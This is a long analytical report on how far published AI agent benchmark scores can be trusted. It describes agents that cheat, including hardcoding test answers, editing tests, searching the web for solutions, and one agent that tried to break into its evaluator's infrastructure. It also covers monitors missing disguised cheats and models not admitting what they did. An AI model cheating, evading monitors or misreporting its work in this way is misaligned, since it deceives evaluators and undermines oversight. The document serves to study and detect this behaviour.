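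The table covers attempts to cheat, so it cannot be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench or Kouremetis's 37.1%, which both concern passes obtained by cheating. AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. A developer or evaluator that did not read transcripts this way would lack that assurance, even with the same agents and tasks.

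The most common methods of cheating were searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the testing software for leaked answers. In one case, a task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but acknowledges that the attempt might have worked against a less secure system. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get answers to a test.

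The misconfigured task shows how an error in a task can lead to cheating. A test that no honest solution can pass lowers the score and also leaves cheating as the only way to succeed. An agent that has run out of legitimate options may then start looking for others. Audits have found such tasks in many popular benchmarks.

### What reviewers miss

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to transcript review by AISI, CAISI and several other groups, reports that reviewing models do well at spotting explicit signs of reward hacking and less well at spotting subtle ones. A `git log` command followed by a copied patch is an explicit sign, for example, but code that handles only the values in the tests is harder to spot because it may look like an ordinary, slightly careless fix.

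Testing the reviewers helps but has limits. AISI used its human-identified examples to estimate how often the monitor misses cheating. Because those examples include only cheating that people had noticed, the estimate leaves out any method that both people and models overlook. The guide recommends human checks throughout, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, a free tool developed under AISI's lead for building and testing reviewers.

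Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help explain why they took a shortcut. Developers do not always give outsiders access to this reasoning. AISI lacked full access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of its analysis. For the other models, the reasoning did not always explain the cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to produce any. In 40% of cases, Sol's reasoning contained no sign of anything unauthorised. In other cases, the written reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it.

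Evaluators also cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the model about it. When AISI questioned models about their runs, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that developers had trained the behaviour away or that models had become better at hiding it. METR makes this point about future models and adds that an outside test before release cannot distinguish between the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

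The public evidence also comes from an unrepresentative set of runs. Meerkat could examine leaderboard entries because their transcripts were available, and IQuestLab's critics could count the copied fixes because the lab had published them. A company that releases only a score cannot be caught this way. But researchers tend to look at the top entries on a leaderboard, and these may well contain more cheating than the rest because cheating raises scores.

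## Controlled experiments on when agents cheat

Transcripts of past runs rarely show what led an agent to cheat, because the runs differ in model, task, harness and instructions all at once. An experiment can change one of these and keep the rest the same. Many of these experiments plant a flaw or a shortcut in the task, so their cheating rates measure how models respond to an opportunity, not how far any published score is wrong.

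### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. The researchers had a model change the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, if a function should return 4, the new test might require 5. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone, follow the description, and stop and report any test that conflicted with it. The researchers discarded any task that the gold patch or an empty patch could still pass, which left 349.

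GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that had one altered value and 54% of those in which a new test contradicted an old one. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that had one altered value. Some cheats were elaborate. For example, when a Django task required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string.

The 76% does not estimate how much cheating inflates real SWE-bench scores, because the real benchmark hides its tests. When the researchers hid the tests too, the pass rate on the impossible tasks fell to almost zero. The agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, since they had lost a legitimate way to check their work.

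*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used problems that agents could mostly solve honestly. It gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with most of the tests and the script that runs them. Nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem. On the 145 sound problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers directly into its code once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On the nine flawed problems, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine is a small sample, but the increase in the rate is large, and it fits AISI's experience with the misconfigured task that set off a security alert.

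### One sentence in the instructions

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested models on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Models were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task is accepted when all tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs. Threatening the model with shutdown had no clear effect, nor did telling it that a human auditor would review every file change.

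The researchers then added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. Cheating stopped in all 280 runs across seven models. Most of these agents had apparently been resolving a conflict between two instructions in favour of the tests. That doesn't fully excuse the cheating, because the three models that cheated in the main experiment identified the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly reported it only 27% of the time.

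The statement about acceptance may have encouraged cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on similar tasks. Luna cheated in 30 of 68 runs when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 runs without that sentence. Its cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% when it saw one accepted cheat by a teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw such a cheat. A harness that lets agents read each other's graded work could therefore cause cheating in a model that rarely cheats alone.

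Stricter wording reduces cheating more on some tasks than on others. On impossible contest problems, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the SWE-bench tasks, it cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. Letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for human intervention had a larger effect, cutting its rate from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

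Instructions had even less effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where the shortcuts were in the data. In one task, the agent builds a program that predicts a number for each record. Records from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test data, so the program can look up a source's past values instead of predicting. Looking up values raises the public score but fails on a hidden set with new sources. Across three such tasks and seven agents, the run was classed as reward hacking in 57.1% of judgments. Warning agents against these shortcuts in the prompt lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

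A judging model found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated, which suggests that they could usually tell where legitimate modelling ends. When Prasad and colleagues moved two of the models to a different harness, the models' cheating rates did not change significantly.

### Shortcuts in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution as well as shortcuts like those a careless test environment might contain. One task was to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a folder left over from the grader and a file that already listed the IDs, and copied them in two steps.

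The exploit rate is the share of runs in which the agent took at least one such shortcut, whether or not its final answer was correct. Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
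| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the harder tasks. A typical honest solution took 23 steps on those tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones, so the shortcut saved more work. A model that never cheats on an easy benchmark may therefore still cheat on a difficult one.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This doesn't show that agents cheat less when an honest solution takes more effort, because the impossible tasks have no honest solution. On a hard task, the agent may have to understand a lot of code before it can cheat.

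### What the two DeepSeek models suggest

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a reward rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. R1-Zero had a much higher exploit rate, as one would expect if the rule had sometimes rewarded shortcuts.

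Thaman acknowledges that comparing V3 with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all of their later training differs. V3, unlike R1-Zero, was trained on example answers, which may have made it less likely to cheat. R1-Zero also writes out long reasoning before it acts, which could help it find shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained partly with reinforcement learning, yet its cheating rate on the standard tasks was zero.

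The sample is also small. The stated sample sizes and margins of error imply about 275 scored attempts per model, or about two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. That gap is too big to be chance. But Thaman reports V3 rates as low as 0.4% on single types of task, which would be less than one exploit, so the description of the sample or the averaging must be incomplete.

Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning is a cleaner comparison. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the rate at which the small model Qwen3-8B exploited tests rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it. But the model trained in an environment built to study reward hacking, and most developers would try to avoid such an environment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared training that rewarded hacks with ordinary training on coding tasks. After ordinary training, two models cheated less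 on the impossible SWE-bench tasks than they had before. On the impossible contest problems, they cheated at rates of 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary training, and 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacks.

Together, these results suggest that the danger comes mostly from rewarding shortcuts during training, which developers can partly control. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a pair of new models, describes using agents to search the training tasks for hacks and giving confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of training attempts, though this excludes any hacks the checks missed.

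### Removing the shortcuts

Thaman then reran the benchmark with four protections. Each lowered the average exploit rate on its own, and together they nearly eliminated the exploits the benchmark can detect.

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% |
| No access to leftover grader files | 4.1% |
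| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict rules for reading answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. That is a better result than the hardening of Terminal-Bench, which lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate by 11 points. But the Terminal-Bench agents were told to break the grader, whereas Thaman's were only trying to finish a task. Thaman's software also detects exploits by fixed rules, so it could miss a new kind of exploit that the protections failed to stop.

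### Three ways to detect a cheat

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors. The first was held-out tests, which the agent never saw. A solution with memorised test answers should pass the visible tests and fail these. Of the fourteen solutions that did, seven were reward hacks, three were rough heuristics that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed both the visible and the held-out tests.

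The second detector flagged any change to the test files. Most of these flags were false alarms, because Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The detector also cannot catch answers written into the solution, which was the most common form of reward hacking.

The third detector, a model that read the problem and the final code, worked best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But there were only 12 known cases in total, and people checked only some of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so other cheats could have gone unnoticed.

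*ImpossibleBench* allows a stricter test of transcript review, because agents can pass its tasks only by cheating. Claude models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the agent changed a Django database setting to match the faulty test and described this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. A transcript review that finds little cheating on tasks in large codebases may therefore have missed much of it.

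### 22 models and three prompts

The Dreadnode study is the largest test of whether instructions reduce cheating on an existing benchmark. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes in the study involved cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt had no rule against cheating. The standard prompt told agents to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. All agents had web search tools.

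That made 1,518 runs. A model judged every transcript, and a program searched for suspicious commands the model had overlooked. The model reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained. Kouremetis excluded 23 runs in which one model had done almost nothing.

Under the baseline prompt there were $22 \times 23 = 506$ runs. Agents passed 210 of them, and 132 of those passes showed no sign of cheating:

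$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{210}{506} = 41.5\%, \qquad \text{solve rate} = \frac{132}{506} = 26.1\%.$$

The other 78 passes involved cheating, and

$$\frac{210 - 132}{210} = \frac{78}{210} = 37.1\%.$$

Kouremetis also reports "cheat propensity", the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat at least once, successfully or not. At baseline it was 33.0% (167 runs), so in 89 runs the agent tried to cheat and still failed the task.

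| Prompt | Cheat propensity | Pass rate | Solve rate | Runs with web cheating | Runs with a search of the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 161 | 15 |
| Standard (21 models) | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 76 | 29 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 25 | 20 |

The stronger prompts mainly stopped web searches. Searching the test environment's own files for the flag did not become less common, and seven models that had never done it at baseline did it under the severe prompt. Kouremetis suggests that the prompts may redirect cheating as well as reduce it. The rise in file searches from 15 to 20 is weak evidence of that because each model ran each task only once, but the severe prompt clearly did not stop them.

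The solve rate, like METR's usual method, counts cheated passes as failures, so it may understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline but only 8 without cheating, so Kouremetis describes its score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard prompt, it passed 20, all without cheating. For the whole group, the baseline pass rate was 15 points above the baseline solve rate but only about 6 or 7 points above the solve rates under the stricter prompts. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate of how much cheating inflated the scores, provided reviewers did not miss more cheating under the stricter prompts.

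Kouremetis and the three co-authors work for Dreadnode, a security company whose software ran the tests and which stands to benefit from a finding that agents need close auditing. They did publish their prompts and the judge's instructions. They also reviewed AI developers' disclosures and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate their models' cybersecurity skills, but none reported checking those results for cheating.

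### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 37.1%

CAISI and Meerkat had also looked for cheating on Cybench and found far less of it. The three studies measured different things, although Kouremetis presents CAISI's and Meerkat's figures as underestimates of the same problem.

| Study | What it counted | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that resulted from cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes that used a published solution or overwrote tests | Passes | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
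| Kouremetis, baseline prompt | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 37.1% (78 of 210) |

Dividing by all runs, as CAISI did, reduces Kouremetis's figure from 37.1% to $78/506 = 15.4\%$. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

Some of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of cheating. Kouremetis counted a search as cheating if the query named the competition or asked for a write-up, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the task itself. CAISI counted a run only if the agent passed because of the answer it looked up.

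Web access matters too. Kouremetis's agents had dedicated search tools, while CAISI's had to reach the web through the command line or Python. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent solved 12.59% of another set of capture-the-flag tasks without web tools and 24.07% with them. Its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, including one in which it installed a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark. Some of the increase may have come from legitimate research.

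Kouremetis also tested mostly newer models than CAISI, whose logs came from 2025 or earlier. In those logs, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable agents in the set, had passed by looking up a solution. Kouremetis reviewed the runs more thoroughly as well, adding the search for suspicious commands after finding that the judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

Kouremetis's other explanation is that other evaluators' standard instructions may already discourage cheating. That does not fit CAISI, which had never told its agents not to look up flags. It may fit AISI, whose tests have explicit rules. AISI counted attempts to cheat, as cheat propensity does, and found them in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. Those rates are well below Kouremetis's baseline of 33.0% but close to the 8.5% and 18.6% under the two prompts that forbade cheating.

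## What happens when outsiders recheck published scores

The tools and instructions an agent is given affect its score when it doesn't cheat, as well as how often it cheats. So when an outsider repeats a company's test and gets a lower score, either the company inflated its result or the outsider set up the test badly.

The simplest comparison uses a test that models take without tools. Epoch AI ran eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the published scores.

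| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the reported score and its own by the standard error of its own score, which was 2 to 3 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

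That test would miss a small bias, because a single model's score would have to be off by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average across all seven is 1.1 points higher. Six or more heads in seven coin tosses happens about 6% of the time, so this could be chance or a slight upward bias. The comparison does rule out large inflation on GPQA for these models. But running an agent benchmark involves many more choices than running GPQA, which has no harness.

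### Reruns of agent benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reran several models on SWE-bench Pro. It ran every model in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's coding tool. The table shows the results from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
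|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | not run | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | not run | 51.4% |

When CAIS ran three OpenAI models in Codex, their scores were within 4 points of those OpenAI published. In Terminus-2, the same models scored 7 to 16 points below OpenAI's figures, while Opus 4.6 scored 3 points above Anthropic's. So GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4 points when each developer runs its own model, but trails by 6 when both run in Terminus-2. Both comparisons are valid. The first is closer to what customers get if they use each company's own tools. The second uses the same harness for both models, but that harness may suit one company's models better.

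CAIS had also hidden the projects' later history and blocked GitHub. Some of the shortfall in OpenAI's scores could therefore be because the models had fewer chances to copy fixes, but the figures can't separate that from the other differences in setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. An outsider who overlooks such copying could confirm an inflated score.

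CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which shows it was running the model properly. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 74% in CAISI's test. DeepSeek reported 80.6%, according to a list of developers' scores published by Morph (2026), a company that sells access to coding models. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit. But in the same setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%, only about 2 points below Anthropic's figure. Either the setup suited DeepSeek's model less well, or DeepSeek's figure was more generous than Anthropic's.

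An outsider's score can also be low because of the outsider's own test setup. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly. Even then, GPT-5.1 scored 68% at Epoch, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch's announcement.

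The largest unexplained gap is in the score for OpenSWE, whose developers reported 62.4% on Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this score with a harness configuration that OpenSWE's developers had supplied. The attempt scored 44.0%, but on only 100 of the 500 tasks. If those 100 were a random sample, chance could explain perhaps 10 points of difference, but the gap was about 18. The researchers left OpenSWE out of their main comparison and were still looking for the cause.

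Most scores never get a second measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, covering 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often an outside leaderboard rather than the model's developer. The share reported only by the developer was 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. In 181 cases, at least two organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold was the same for benchmarks of every size, so some of the 94 differences may be ordinary sampling error.

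### How settings change a score

The harness affects scores more than any other setting, according to Epoch AI. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect from one part of a harness. The experiment gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens and tested it on 169 tasks from Verified. The model solved 43 tasks when the harness kept the whole conversation, and 72 when it shortened old tool output and stepped in if the agent got stuck.

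Liu and Han found less dramatic differences when they ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Four of the models also attempted about 445 Verified tasks, giving twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses. In eight of these, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many.

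Each exception involved a particular pairing of model and harness. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led one of the others by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The studies are consistent if most mature harnesses perform about equally well except when one handles something badly for a particular model. An outsider can't know in advance which pairings will have this problem.

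Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Its system shut down any container that exceeded the task's recommended memory, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short spikes. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested the same model and harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

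Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not change the score significantly. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing many software packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Removing the limit altogether raised the score by 6 points compared with enforcing it strictly. On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

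Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours per task. Leading models now rarely run out of time.

Outsiders may also access a model through a different interface from the one its developer uses. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on Verified from its newer interface, and the Chinese company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. According to Epoch, the biggest source of evaluation errors is faults in the service that hosts the model, especially when the model is new. The first outside scores are therefore often the least reliable, even though new models get the most attention.

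Finally, evaluators choose which tasks to run, which tools to give the model and how many trials to average. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and later models on all 500, while OpenAI used 477 for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic also stopped using a planning tool after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It averaged Opus 4.5's score over 5 trials, Opus 4.6's over 25 and Opus 4.7's over 5. OpenAI averaged over 4 trials where it gave details.

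These changes probably matter less than they seem to. Averaging over more trials makes a score steadier but does not raise it on average. Leaving out tasks could matter more. Epoch also omits 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, but it calculated that omitting them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The scoring rule can matter far more. *Rollout Cards* (2026) describes applying different rules to saved results without rerunning any agent. On τ-bench, changing the grader moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, the same submissions scored 34.2% if success meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal.

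### The launch tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models in the same week of September 2026, each with a comparison table. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables and found that the same model sometimes had very different scores on what appeared to be the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
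| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The AutomationBench score Meta reported for Opus 5 is nearly twice the one Anthropic reported, so Meta was not simply making its rivals look bad. Marie suspects the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, budgets or scoring rules.

Google's table also gave Opus 5 a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, but Google copied the number from Anthropic's announcement, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's result. OpenAI's table repeats whole sequences of Anthropic's figures for other models, which Marie takes as strong evidence that OpenAI copied them too. Copying a rival's score can be fairer than running the rival's model in an unfamiliar setup, but it means that the same number in three tables may come from a single measurement.

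On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the launch scores were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so about two tasks separate the top three models. Even under identical conditions, that gap would be too small to rank them.

Copying is also common among smaller developers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with freely downloadable weights and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only 8 reran the competing models in a single setup, and only 8 included any third-party evaluation.

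### What benchmark papers disclose

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know how the original evaluators ran it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA, and four older non-agent benchmarks. It scored each paper on how well it identified the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item.

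The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None gave a permanent identifier for its test environment, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may download different software.

The harness item, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it lowers it. In their table, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that item, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36.

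The cost scores also look inconsistent. One older paper received full marks for reporting the cost of training, while the SWE-bench paper reported training time and received zero. Giving the older paper zero as well would lower the older group's average to about 0.59, which still leaves a wide gap.

The audit covered only twelve papers, and a single auditor scored them all in one pass. The papers were all academic, so the audit doesn't cover companies' announcements. Reuel and colleagues have some evidence on those. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, they checked whether each party had stated basic settings such as the length limit on replies. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of this information and developers none.

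### Errors on independent leaderboards

A leaderboard whose organisers run every agent themselves avoids many of these problems, but its software can still go wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) checked the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) using only its published files.

HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes a booking, the general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower. That gap would suggest that a general-purpose agent is much worse at customer service than a specialised one.

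The gap came from how conversations ended. τ-bench grades an attempt only if the agent uses a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general harness usually sent a final message and quit, so neither happened, and τ-bench recorded a zero without checking the booking database. It graded 98% of attempts with the specialised harness and 51% with the general one.

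Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded attempts. This raised the general harness's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

Most of that gain came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. τ-bench passes these if the database is unchanged, so some of the new passes may be as undeserved as the do-nothing agent's. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. However, the agent had made the required change in the 23 newly passed attempts on those tasks, which HAL had recorded as failures.

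Liu found two more errors in HAL's files. The leaderboard's software had counted some model calls twice, so 44 of the 94 entries that Liu could match to a log showed double the true cost of the run. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the doubling affected only some entries, it distorted cost comparisons between them.

The other error was in the transcripts. The grader runs the reference solution to work out the correct final state, and the software had saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed a complete correct solution. Anyone who searched these records for cheating or trained a model on them would have been using the grader's actions along with the agent's.

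Correcting a grader can introduce new errors. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lets users regrade saved runs with newer software. One announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the software misidentified the type of test in four files and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed the results as normal.

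Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September. The maintainers reproduced all three, confirmed them by 7 October, and added warnings to the leaderboard, but in early November they had still not corrected the scores and costs. Liu also published a correction to the first report, which had missed 73 attempts that the grader had scored.

On balance, this episode reflects well on HAL, because outsiders could not have found the same errors in a company's unpublished logs.

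### Choosing the best of several runs

A company could also raise a score honestly measured on every run by publishing only the best one. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks on average. The usual formula for sampling error gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 1.8\%, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{89}} \approx 4.2\%$$

for SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89. The best of five equally good tries is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true level. Publishing only that try would therefore add about 2 points on Verified and 5 on Terminal-Bench, with no change in the agent.

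These figures are upper bounds for reruns on the same tasks. The formula assumes an independent 80% chance of passing each task, but some tasks are easy for an agent and others are impossible. If an agent always passed the same 400 tasks and always failed the other 100, every run would score 80%, and choosing the best run would not raise the score.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the real variation by running twelve setups ten times each on Verified. Across setups, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. One of the strongest setups averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of what the formula predicts. Picking the best of five runs would add about 1.3 points to its score.

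Averaging the runs removes this gain, so the companies that report averages over several trials deserve some credit. Choosing among different settings, as OpenAI did with Astra's effort levels, is harder to assess because one setting may really be better. The bounds do not apply when a developer tries five harnesses and publishes the best result, since the gain could then be larger and partly real.

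The best-known precedent comes from LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised it for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tried 27 variants there before announcing Llama 4, according to the blog post *State of Benchmarks*. If all 27 were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level. There is no comparable evidence that a company has done this on an agent benchmark, but outsiders could not detect it from a published score.

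Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. On the tests in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, some of them private, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. If outsiders had rerun only DeepSeek's chosen tests and matched every score, they would still have missed this difference. CAISI is part of the US government and so is not a neutral judge of a Chinese model, but it had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance.

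## Retiring benchmarks, refreshing tasks and counting cost

A company that chooses which benchmarks to report can also stop reporting one. This can be an improvement, since scores on a leaked or broken test mislead readers. OpenAI retired two coding benchmarks in 2026, the second of which it had recommended as a replacement for the first.

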